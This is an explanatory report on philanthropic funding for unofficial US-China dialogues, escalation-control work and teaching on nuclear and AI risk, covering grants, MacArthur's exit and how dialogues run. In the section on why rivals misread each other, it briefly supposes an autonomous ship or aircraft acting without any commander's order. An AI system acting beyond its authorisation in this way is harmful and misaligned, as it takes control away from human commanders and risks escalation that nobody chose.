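# Philanthropic Funding for Track II Dialogues, Escalation Control and Teaching on AI and Nuclear Risk

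## What this work is and who does it

Track II diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. The participants cannot commit their governments, but they can explore questions their governments are not discussing, or are discussing badly. Private foundations pay for some of these talks on nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence (AI). They also pay people to design hotlines and notification rules that might keep an incident from growing into a war, and to teach others about the weapons and the other side.

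A meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 gives an idea of the scale. About half a dozen Americans, including former officials and scholars, met for two days in a hotel conference room with a Chinese delegation of scholars and analysts that included several former officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). David Santoro, who runs the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, organised the American side. At least some of the money came through Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a $200,000 grant for these talks.

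The Americans wanted to know whether China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Santoro later told Reuters that the Chinese delegates were convinced China would win such a war by conventional means (Reuters story, published in Dawn as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*, 2024). The delegates also said that China still held to its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and had no interest in matching the American arsenal. Santoro said a report on the discussions would go to the US government but would not be made public.

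The reassurance is weaker than it sounds. When asked what China would do if it were losing, the Chinese experts said it would not lose. Their reported answer does not contradict the Pentagon's assessment from the previous October that China would consider nuclear use if defeat over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. The account also rests on two American delegates, since the Chinese side did not comment. An official reading the report in Washington would learn how well-connected Chinese experts wanted the United States to see their country's policy. That has some value, particularly when official channels carry so little, but it is far from a commitment.

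### The three tracks

Track I diplomacy means official talks between governments, whose representatives can commit their states. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who cannot make such commitments. Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a private capacity. According to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials who speak for themselves can go beyond their talking points and hear directly how the other side sees their policies, but participants may speak more openly and get past an impasse when no officials are present.

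The American diplomat Joseph Montville, in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), traces the term to an article he co-wrote in 1981. That first definition assumed that appeals to good will and reasonableness could resolve or ease a conflict. People who run talks between nuclear powers today tend to assume less. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Montville's 1987 claim that track two is in no way a substitute for official relations has lasted better. The State Department took much the same line on the Shanghai meeting, which it knew about but did not attend. US law also limits unofficial talks, since the Logan Act of 1799 makes some kinds of unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments a crime.

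Track 1.5 and track II dialogues are hard to tell apart in practice. The Shanghai meeting revived a series that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs its own dialogues, uses as its example of track 1.5. The 2017 round in Beijing drew some 80 experts, officials, military officers and observers, all in their private capacity, according to Pacific Forum's *Eleventh China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2017). The State Department did not attend the 2024 talks, which Reuters called both "Track Two" and "semi-official".

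Participants in Track II dialogues vary widely in how close they are to government. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes a range from people wholly outside official life, through people who hold no office but are close to their governments, to serving officials acting privately. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, supported a recent dialogue in Beijing and lists a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of US Strategic Command among the American participants. One of the Chinese scholars sat on the standing committee of a national political advisory body. Few people would call these participants outsiders, though none of them could sign an agreement for their government.

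Organisers told Founders Pledge that each side expects the other to brief its government afterwards, whether or not an official attended. Chinese participants come only with their government's permission. An American participant in talks on AI and biological risks said he assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on his delegation. He did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would reach decision-makers sooner. Founders Pledge concludes that the term "track 1.5" is of little use, and it advises against funding any dialogue with no link to policymaking. This seems right as a guide for funders, because the term describes who attended, and funders also need to know whom the participants will talk to afterwards.

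### Why rivals misread each other

Much of the case for this work rests on the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. His example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had cause for alarm whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw only a weapon aimed at itself. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because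 the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to their own navy.

The severity of the security dilemma depends on what a state could lose by trusting too much. A country that could survive any surprise attack has what Jervis calls a margin of time and error, so it can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. That margin shrinks in both of the dangers that concern funders in this field.

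One risk is nuclear use through error or misreading. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a state uses to oversee its weapons and to order or withhold their use. It can fail if a system gives a false warning, someone acts without authority, or leaders mistake an exercise for the start of a war. NTI (2026) uses the phrase "unauthorized, accidental, or mistaken use" in a summary of US-China talks on what it calls nuclear fail-safe.

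Something like the last of these seems to have come close to happening in 2020, though with conventional forces. Parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that an American attack in the South China Sea was imminent, and General Mark Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that China had first raised these fears in unofficial dialogues, and that they reached the US defence leadership from there. If so, the episode is a very good example of how such talks can help. However, this account rests on one unnamed source, and we don't know whether the fears would have reached US leaders by another route a few days later.

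AI is the other danger. Software that detects a threat, recommends a response or acts on it faster than human staff can check takes away the time in which, on Jervis's argument, a cautious state could wait. An autonomous ship or aircraft may also do something that no commander ordered, and a rival could not easily tell the malfunction from an attack. Edelman says that both Washington and Beijing worry about "sleepwalking" into a conflict in a way like this.

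AI capabilities are also harder to observe than fleets. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software, although computing hardware may leave traces. Exaggerated claims can therefore push a rival to pursue capabilities that nobody has. Founders Pledge describes a hypothetical case in which one state sees another gathering huge amounts of computing power and suspects it is training a transformative system. Scientists who knew each other from a dialogue could at least ask about it, but this would help only if those on the other side knew the answer and felt free to give it.

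Talks cannot resolve every conflict between rivals. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) separated security dilemmas that come from mistrust, which better understanding could overcome, from "deep" ones. In a deep security dilemma, both sides might give up expansion if they could be safe, but shifting power, new technology or their own demanding ideas of safety make that safety unattainable. If each side feels secure only with the larger army, for example, candour will not satisfy both. Other conflicts arise because a state wants what another has. Dialogue may then usefully confirm that the rival is hostile, but it will not reduce the hostility. US-China relations probably contain some of each, and people who disagree about the value of these talks often disagree about the proportions.

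### From a grant to an agreement

Funders support three kinds of work. The first is the dialogues themselves.

Another kind of work is designing escalation-control mechanisms, which are standing arrangements such as a hotline or a duty to notify. A private group can draft the rule and work out who would answer a call at night, but only governments can install and staff the line. NTI (2025), summarising an earlier round of its fail-safe talks, made the more modest suggestion that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council might produce a glossary, a set of principles and best practices, or a joint statement.

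Teaching, the slowest of the three, includes university courses, fellowships and the seats that some dialogues keep for younger people. It is meant to enlarge what scholars call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share methods and beliefs about a problem and whom governments consult.

All three kinds of work follow roughly the same path. Funding pays for people's time and for somewhere to meet or study. A convener, the institute or university that organises a dialogue, chooses the participants and the agenda. The participants produce ideas or information about how the other side thinks. These must then reach officials, a step that practitioners call transfer. It may happen through a confidential memo, a briefing, an op-ed, or a former participant who takes a government job. Officials compare what they hear with intelligence and other sources. If they are persuaded, and their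 counterparts abroad have reached similar conclusions, the two governments may agree on a treaty or, more often, a procedure they can use without one.

The process can fail at any stage, and the last stage is the hardest. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, gives an example from his own work. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, Chinese experts told the Americans that Beijing might soon be ready for official nuclear talks, and several said they would recommend them. By then the dialogue had good people, a shared vocabulary and a route to officials, but Beijing kept refusing official talks. Santoro calls the question of whether the years of unofficial talks moved anyone towards official ones "most certainly unanswerable". The two governments held official talks in November 2023, but these soon stalled.

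He also doubts the value of expert communities as an end in themselves, and points out that the American and Russian ones neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their countries. This objection is strongest against grants for teaching, which are the furthest removed from any agreement. But it may go too far, because a network of experts could still help in the smaller number of crises in which leaders are looking for a way out.

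### Why governments leave gaps

Governments have far more money than foundations and a much greater stake in avoiding war, so why do they not do all of this themselves?

Outside experts do this work partly because government officials lack the time. Officials deal with immediate dangers before ones that may arrive in five years. Edelman, who has worked in government, says officials cannot sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every question, and hope that outside experts will.

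Talking to an adversary can also look like weakness at home, and a proposal that the other side publicly rejects embarrasses whoever made it. Officials can avoid these risks by asking unofficial participants to suggest an idea, which the officials can disown if it goes badly. However, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* recounts that many of Montville's fellow diplomats thought unofficial dialogues irrelevant and that some thought them a nuisance.

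Western governments also struggle to hire people who understand AI, and even fewer people understand both AI governance and US-China relations. Founders Pledge calls the help of outside specialists a "diplomatic subsidy" because they do work that under-resourced diplomats would otherwise have to do or leave undone. It also argues that, because China is a closed society, a foundation can hardly pay for policy research and advocacy in Beijing as it can in Washington, so a dialogue is one of the few ways to put a question to people who advise the Chinese leadership. That access also makes it easy for Beijing to suspect an influence operation.

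Finally, administrations change, and relations between states worsen. In 2016, the United States and China jointly opened a centre outside Beijing for work on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear materials and facilities. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on this work. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial dialogue there, with the use of AI in nuclear security on the agenda (NTI, 2026).

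Governments sometimes pay for this work too. Two US defence bodies supported the 2017 nuclear dialogue in Beijing. Reuters reported that the talks stalled after the Trump administration withdrew funding in 2019. Santoro's paper instead emphasises that the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants had fallen sharply from 2018, and that much of the funding ended as a result. Both may be true, but they have different implications for a foundation. Reuters' account suggests that private money rescued something useful after a change of politics, while Santoro's suggests that the dialogue had already lost much of its access when the government stopped paying. Earlier rounds had included PLA officers who dealt with Chinese nuclear weapons, whereas the military men in Shanghai, according to Reuters, had all left the service.

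## Who pays for it, and how much

The $200,000 grant for the Shanghai talks is large for this field. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, philanthropists together give $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States, so the grant would be 5% to 20% of a year's funding.

Founders Pledge does not break this estimate down, and it has an interest in a low figure because it asks donors for money on the ground that the work is underfunded. The estimate also depends on how much of a programme's budget is counted as diplomacy. A think tank's programme on China, for example, may hold two meetings a year with Chinese scholars and spend the rest of its budget on research. The estimate excludes government money.

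Better records exist for nuclear issues as a whole, which include research, advocacy and public education as well as talks. Most published totals come from one set of grant records, which the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, compiles with Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations and has absorbed Foundation Center, the group's earlier partner. The *Peace and Security Funding Index* (Foundation Center and Peace and Security Funders Group, 2016) gives a total of $29.8 million for 2013, and the 2019 index (Candid and Peace and Security Funders Group) gives $48.1 million for 2017. The same partners run an online database, the Peace and Security Funding Map. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written for a forecasting site in about 2022, lists yearly totals copied from the map. Alexandra Toma, who ran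 the funders' group but wrote in her own name, put private funding at about $47 million a year in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022).

| What the figure covers | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear issues (index) | 2013 | $29.8 million | Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group |
| Nuclear issues (index) | 2017 | $48.1 million | Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group |
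| Nuclear issues (map) | 2016 | $45.9 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues (map) | 2017 | $72.9 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues (map) | 2018 | $83.7 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues (map) | 2019 | $49.8 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues (map) | 2020 | $33.5 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues (map) | 2021 | $27.2 million | Manifold |
| Nuclear issues, yearly average | Apparently 2014–2020 | About $47 million | Toma |
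| Nuclear issues, forecast | After 2023 | About $42 million a year | Toma |
| Unofficial diplomacy involving the US | Recent years | $1–4 million a year | Founders Pledge |

These totals conflict less than they seem to. Toma's figure is an average, so it can be much lower than the map's peak of $83.7 million without contradicting it. If it covers 2014 to 2020, as her figures for individual donors do, it fits the map as long as funding was about $22 million in both 2014 and 2015. That amount is quite possible, though somewhat below the index's total for 2013.

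The two figures for 2017 are harder to reconcile, since the map's is one and a half times the index's. Foundations may have reported more grants after the index came out. The map may also include grants from one foundation to another, which the 2016 index left out to avoid counting the same money twice. Double counting can happen in this field because some organisations both receive and give grants. Ploughshares, for example, funds nuclear work and has received money from the MacArthur Foundation, for many years one of the field's largest donors.

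Late reporting probably also exaggerates the fall after 2018. The map's total for 2021 is $27.2 million, but MacArthur alone awarded $21.3 million to 28 organisations at around that time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. If all of that belongs to 2021, the map's total leaves less than $6 million for all other donors, which is hard to believe. The decline may well be real, but the last year or two of the series should carry little weight.

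None of these totals shows funding for dialogue separately. The 2016 index counted the full value of a grant in every category it touched, so adding the categories together would count some grants more than once. It put most grants under "other", often because donors had described them too vaguely. In the 2017 data, the nearest categories are "peace negotiations" ($0.7 million in 10 grants) and "national security, foreign policy and diplomacy" ($27 million in 171 grants). A US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons could appear under either of these, under nuclear issues, or under all three.

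### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on international security in 1984. *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's closing account of the programme, puts its earlier giving for nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. Toma counts about $15 million a year from MacArthur between 2014 and 2020, roughly a third of her total for the field. Inside Philanthropy's figure is nearer $20 million a year.

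In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", fixed-term programmes with very ambitious goals. It wanted to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur expected its grants to help strengthen the treaties and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons by 2025, so that an agreement on the materials could be negotiated by 2030. It supported unofficial dialogues as one way to do this.

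The foundation hired a consultancy to check whether this was working. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* covers 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth a total of $100.8 million. The evaluators credited grantees with usable policy ideas and some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium-fuel plant in South Carolina. They also found that grantees had kept communication open between rival states, but classed this as "palliative" progress, meaning that it softened a decline without reversing it. While the grants were running, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. ORS Impact saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 or 2030.

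The evaluators were fairly confident that dialogues and briefings had made officials better informed, but they had much weaker evidence that this led to a more stable set of treaties. The numbers of nuclear-armed states and weapons had not risen, but the evaluators could not connect this to the grants. Their possible explanations for the missing connection included hostile politics, inadequate data and gaps in MacArthur's reasoning about how one result would lead to the next. The evaluation did not determine which of these applied, though they have very different implications for a donor.

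In February 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field. Valerie Chang, who led the programme, and her colleagues Kalionzes and Schlater gave the missing line of sight as the reason in a reflection on what they called a bittersweet year. Chang told Inside Philanthropy that every Big Bet had a time limit and a midpoint review, but the foundation later acknowledged that it had ended this one earlier than planned.

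The evaluation does not quite justify that decision. ORS Impact had said there was no clear path to the 2025 goal unless politics improved and MacArthur changed its strategy, but it also listed openings for further work. Missing an extraordinarily ambitious target is also weak evidence that the grants were not worth making. In its closing account, MacArthur says ORS Impact found that the grantees had a "significant impact" on reducing nuclear risk. That is more positive than the evaluators' own words support, and it makes the exit harder to understand.

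Michael Krepon made the most pointed criticism in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. He had spent much of his career at the Stimson Center, a think tank that MacArthur supported. He argued that the foundation had set its grantees an impossible test and then left when they failed it. In his view, large problems of this kind need managing year after year, and a year without nuclear war is a success. Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice president, wrote underneath that he agreed the decision was shortsighted.

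I think most people in the field would agree with Krepon about the test, but the one he proposes instead is too easy to pass. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, including in years when foundations gave very little, so every grant succeeds by his measure. Funders need a measure that is harder to meet than the absence of a catastrophe but easier than the abolition of plutonium stocks.

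MacArthur can also be criticised for leaving at a bad time, whatever its past grants had achieved. Joan Rohlfing of NTI said that donors should be putting more into the problem, and Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Yet Toma estimated the shortfall at only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, expected to start giving about $10 million a year. Her prediction is consistent with that estimate only if the new money would go to different people, or on worse terms. She did note that several organisations relied on MacArthur and had few other large donors.

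MacArthur gave its grantees some time to adjust. It set aside about $30 million for a final round of grants, which it called the capstone, in 2021 to 2023. The last awards actually went out in 2022, for work that was due to finish in 2024. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) accounts for nearly $26 million of it:

- $12.8 million in flexible support for ten established organisations, partly to sustain dialogues
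- $5.5 million to bring new people and organisations into the field
- $4.3 million for research that questions nuclear deterrence
- $3.1 million for work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power

Half of this money kept established organisations going, but much of the rest went to purposes with no direct connection to talks between rivals.

The evaluation drew on interviews with 68 people over 20 months. It rated the ten established organisations' efforts to prepare for the loss of MacArthur's funding as "good". All ten had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found at least some to replace MacArthur's. Most were anxious about carrying on as before, a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor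 working conditions. If that was common, their departure undid part of what the final grants funded.

One grantee used the time to persuade an individual donor to match its MacArthur award, and another proposed to put its last grant into an endowment for a permanent fellowship. The foundation's staff concluded that a donor should start with a concrete plan for leaving. Other donors had left the field before. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites Wallerstein's figures, in which the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. The Ford and W. Alton Jones foundations withdrew in the following decade, and the Hewlett Foundation made the last grants of its temporary nuclear programme in 2014.

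### Who pays now

The largest recent commitment to nuclear work comes from a group led by Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that receives grants. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation, Longview, Founders Pledge and the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, add that an anonymous donor also contributed.

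The consortium gives about a third as much per year as MacArthur used to. Even that may overstate the new money, because Carnegie Corporation and Longview were already funding nuclear work and might have given some of their contribution to the field anyway. The consortium's main advantage is that donors review the same applications and can match each other's money while still making their own decisions.

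Demand for this money far exceeds supply. Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call, and 12 received a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Nine of the 12 grants were below $500,000, which Axios had reported as the probable minimum. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation, joined the consortium in January 2026. A second call in April offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million. Decisions are likely in late autumn or winter, according to the foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

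Outside the consortium, Founders Pledge is probably the donor most focused on dialogue. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that donors contributed $10.8 million to its programme in 2025, but the programme also covers AI safety and biosecurity, and some of the money went into a fund that invests for future decades. Six of the grants that year supported dialogues or ways to make them more useful. The organisation also advises outside donors who pay grantees directly. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists both the Shanghai grant and a much larger one to the Carnegie Endowment as "advised" grants, so the money came from philanthropists whom it does not name.

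| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pacific Forum, US-China nuclear dialogue | $200,000 | Founders Pledge |
| January 2024 | Carnegie Endowment, "Averting Armageddon" project | $2,504,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum, new US-China-Russia dialogue | $250,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2025 | Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute, research on how to end a nuclear war | $400,000 | Founders Pledge |
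| January 2026 | Inter Mediate, crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| January 2026 | Council on Strategic Risks, three-part dialogue on nuclear weapons in space | $487,000 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| October 2026 | Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute, dialogues on AI and nuclear risk | $100,000 | Founders Pledge |
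| October 2026 | US-China discussions and a US-Russia exercise on conflict in space | $80,000 | Founders Pledge |

These awards give a rough check on the estimate of $1 million to $4 million a year. The two January 2026 grants in the table total $927,000, perhaps for more than one year's work. If the other five dialogue grants that Founders Pledge made in 2025 were about as large as Pacific Forum's, the six together would add $1.5 million. Other donors support talks too, so the upper half of the range seems more likely than the lower. The total also depends heavily on whether the Carnegie Endowment grant counts as diplomacy, since that grant alone would be more than half of the $4 million upper estimate for a year.

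Longview appears in ten of the consortium's first twelve awards, which makes it one of the main successors to MacArthur. Carl Robichaud, who directs its nuclear programme, previously ran nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation. Longview expected in 2022 to give $10 million a year, but it is not clear from its published awards whether it has done so.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a much bigger donor overall, but its funding for this work is harder to determine. Toma credited it and Carnegie Corporation with much of the funding for work on emerging technologies. Founders Pledge names it as a partner in biosecurity. It is not a named member of the nuclear consortium, so its overall giving is a poor guide to how much money is available for talks between nuclear rivals.

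Ploughshares has long made smaller grants. Its *2021 Annual Report* lists $20,000 for a policy dialogue at the Carnegie Endowment, $50,000 for research at the Cato Institute and $75,000 for journalism at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Ploughshares also works on public communication, and in 2024 it opened a "story center" to help nuclear groups respond to current events.

Several donors pay for similar talks, so some of the effort overlaps. Leading Chinese AI experts have been invited to several dialogues on much the same subjects, while other subjects get no attention. Founders Pledge responded by starting and funding the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum at the US National Academies in Washington. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* does not state the size of the grant. It describes a plan for two meetings a year,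 at which organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India would meet donors and officials from bodies such as the State Department and the National Security Council.

This could be a cheap way to improve transfer, since an official could hear about many dialogues in one sitting. Founders Pledge says the Conclave has already attracted other funders. But gathering so many organisers in a room with American officials carries a risk. Participants are supposed to respect each dialogue's confidentiality rules. A Chinese delegate who hears about the arrangement may still reasonably wonder how much of what he says will be repeated there, though he probably expects reports to reach Washington anyway.

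### How the terms of a grant shape the work

The length of a grant affects what a convener can attempt. A grant of $20,000 can help pay for a meeting, but it cannot pay someone to stay in touch with the other side for the rest of the year. A convener with money for one round must start raising funds for the next when it should be briefing officials about the last. Participants may also hold back if they doubt there will be a second meeting. Toma argues more generally that large, multi-year commitments let organisations attract talented people and take risks in a way that small, occasional grants do not.

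Short grants have an advantage too, because they let a donor see whether useful people attend before it commits more money. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Security and Technology a pilot grant of this kind for US-China dialogues. Santoro described Chinese participants becoming less senior, which suggests why a donor might want this option. Perhaps the best arrangement is a multi-year commitment that depends on the quality of the delegations, though the donor would have to judge that quality without attending the dialogues.

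A restricted grant pays for a named project, whereas general support lets an organisation decide how to spend the money. In 2013 donors gave only 20% of peace and security money as general support, and just over a third of them made any such grants. MacArthur's final grants were unusually flexible. MacArthur Foundation's *Arms Control Association* records $650,000 over two years for that group's general operations, following a one-year grant of $400,000. General support is especially useful in a crisis, when a convener may need to arrange an unbudgeted call or visit.

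Grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that flexible funding was invaluable. This is weak evidence on its own, since few organisations would tell a donor they preferred more conditions. Toma favours flexible funding but describes its main danger, which is that some donors keep a favourite organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years, with enough money to survive but too little to do its work well. A restricted grant for a dialogue carries less of this risk because it ends when the dialogue does.

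MacArthur's exit shows the danger of depending on one donor, and the new arrangements have only partly reduced it. Carnegie Corporation, Longview or both contributed to every one of the consortium's first twelve awards. The members decide separately, but they read the same proposals and compare notes, so they may well become interested in the same work and lose interest at the same time. Persbo and Seyle regard joint review as a strength because donors can learn from each other. Donors probably do learn this way, but an applicant who fails to persuade one member may now lose several chances at once.

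The other side in a dialogue may also care who is paying. American government support can make a meeting look like an extension of American policy, and a donor with shares in an AI company has a stake in any rules the delegates discuss. Founders Pledge says it fills gaps where larger funders' money is too politically constrained or "too closely associated with specific actors". It does not name them, and its own donors are entrepreneurs whose business interests might attract the same suspicion.

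Money from a third country may help. The Global Challenges Foundation is Swedish, and the US-China talks on AI that began in 2019 had support from Minderoo, an Australian foundation, and the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles. Both sides could also contribute, though money from CUSEF in Hong Kong will reassure Chinese participants more than it will reassure Congress. How much these arrangements change what delegates are willing to say is largely guesswork.

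Disclosure is easier to improve. The consortium lists unnamed "other funder(s)" for ten of its twelve awards, including one for a Carnegie Endowment project on relations between China and the West and one for research on US-China confidence-building measures. It has also paid the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources. Funding both kinds of work is not improper, and the estimate may make the talks better informed. But a cautious official in Beijing who is deciding whether to let a scholar attend could look up the estimate and could not identify all the donors.

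## How an unofficial dialogue works

The meeting lasts only a few days. Beforehand, someone has to choose a subject, find a partner on the other side and persuade useful people to come. Afterwards, the participants have to work out what they learned and get it to officials who might use it.

### Before the meeting

Conveners often choose a subject that governments are not discussing. For example, Santoro describes how experts at think tanks and universities started their own US-China talks on nuclear weapons because of the lack of official ones. The lack of official talks matters more as China's arsenal grows. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) cites estimates of about 600 Chinese warheads now and 1,000 by 2030.

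The most important subjects are often the hardest to get people to talk about. In May 2023 the National Committee on American Foreign Policy held its first in-person US-China dialogue since the pandemic. According to NCAFP (2023), participants wanted the two countries to cooperate on less sensitive issues first, to restore some trust. A meeting in Vienna in December 2025 took a similar approach by discussing AI and nuclear energy, a much easier subject than AI and nuclear weapons. Some people in the field go further and claim that meeting matters more than the topic. Founders Pledge partly accepts this when the aim is trust, but not otherwise. An easy subject is probably a reasonable way to start, provided the donor asks when the harder ones will follow.

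The next choice is the convener, and a US-China dialogue usually has one on each side. Pacific Forum ran the Shanghai talks with a Chinese institute, CFISS. A third party can also moderate, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) did at the Vienna meeting, which it organised with a research centre in California and another in Vienna, according to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). The organisers held it the day after a two-day International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) symposium on the same subject, which presumably saved some participants a trip. Donors mainly want a convener who can attract people whom officials listen to. Every applicant will claim this ability, and donors can check it only by asking people who know the policy world on each side.

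Delegations should be of roughly equal rank, according to Founders Pledge, which cites researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. Senior people on one side also help to attract senior people on the other. A lack of confidence can also keep people away from talks. According to Carnegie's *Making U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Dialogue Effective* (2011), the Chinese nuclear scholar Li Bin gave this as the reason the Second Artillery, then the branch of the Chinese military in charge of land-based missiles, was avoiding direct talks with the Pentagon. He said its people had military rather than scientific expertise and little experience of discussing nuclear policy. He thought unofficial dialogues could help them gain confidence.

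Conveners should also tell their own governments what they are planning. Officials may have questions they would like answered, or may warn that a subject would interfere with official talks. The convener then settles the agenda, rules out some topics if necessary, and asks participants for papers. Founders Pledge suggests that if one side keeps bringing long research reports on the misuse of AI and the other brings nothing, the second may start its own research to avoid embarrassment.

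Participants can disagree even about the order of business. Santoro discussed his US-China dialogue at a Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) meeting in January 2026. JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026) records that much of the discussion concerned the two sides' different priorities on arms control, risk reduction and openness about their arsenals.

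### The meeting and its cost

In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, but they may speak more candidly during breaks. Nearly every organiser and participant Founders Pledge interviewed stressed that meeting in person is important, and several recommended drinks in the evening.

Participants in an unofficial dialogue assume that everyone else will report to their government, but it still matters whether they talk in a formal session or over dinner. According to Founders Pledge, formal sessions are easy to monitor, and participants may need to be heard giving the official position. Once they have done so, they can say something else over dinner and choose how much of it to report.

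Participants can also learn from what they see. A delegation's membership gives some idea of how seriously its government takes the subject, and seating and speaking order may show whose opinion counts. For example, if Chinese officials ignore an eminent AI safety researcher on their own side, the Americans should give less weight to her assurances about Chinese policy. Founders Pledge also lists facial expressions and body language, but these seem much less reliable.

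A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, in Founders Pledge's experience. The money pays for hotel and conference rooms for about a week, and for briefings before and after the meeting. Business-class flights, good hotels and fees paid to participants can raise the cost. Founders Pledge argues that senior people may not come without them, and that comfortable surroundings encourage frank conversation. This may well be true, but people who benefit from these perks also have a reason to defend them, so a donor could reasonably ask which participants would have stayed at home otherwise.

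Philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million each year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States, enough for 5 to 20 sessions at $200,000 each. The real number is probably lower, because keeping in touch with the other side between meetings also takes money. Founders Pledge argues that dialogues compare well with research papers, roundtables and op-eds aimed at the same officials. It gives no costs for those alternatives, so the comparison is hard to check.

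### Debriefing, transfer and the next round

A careful convener gathers its own side soon after the last session for what practitioners call a "hotwash". Participants compare notes, discuss which claims they believe and mark the ones that might be false or exaggerated. It is best to do this before anyone writes a memo that presents an informal remark as established fact.

Participants then pass what they learned to their governments, in some cases very informally. A former official who took part in talks on AI and biological risks said that people like him could debrief old colleagues "over a beer", and that he hoped the same happened on the Chinese side. An American convener has little control over the Chinese briefings. It can ask its Chinese partner whom the delegates will brief, but it cannot easily find out whether they did so or what they said.

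Published reports reach more people but usually contain less. The public summary of the Vienna meeting came out just over five weeks later. According to the summary, the experts wanted no "race to the bottom" on safety and thought the two countries could use AI to help others run nuclear power stations more safely. Few governments would object to either point. If the meeting produced anything more useful, the participants will have passed it on by other means.

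Then the convener has to decide whether to hold another round. Early rounds may achieve little that an outsider would notice. Santoro (2022) recalls that American and Chinese nuclear experts needed several years to build trust, or more exactly to agree on "rules of engagement" that let them discuss substance. This slow start strengthens the case for multi-year grants.

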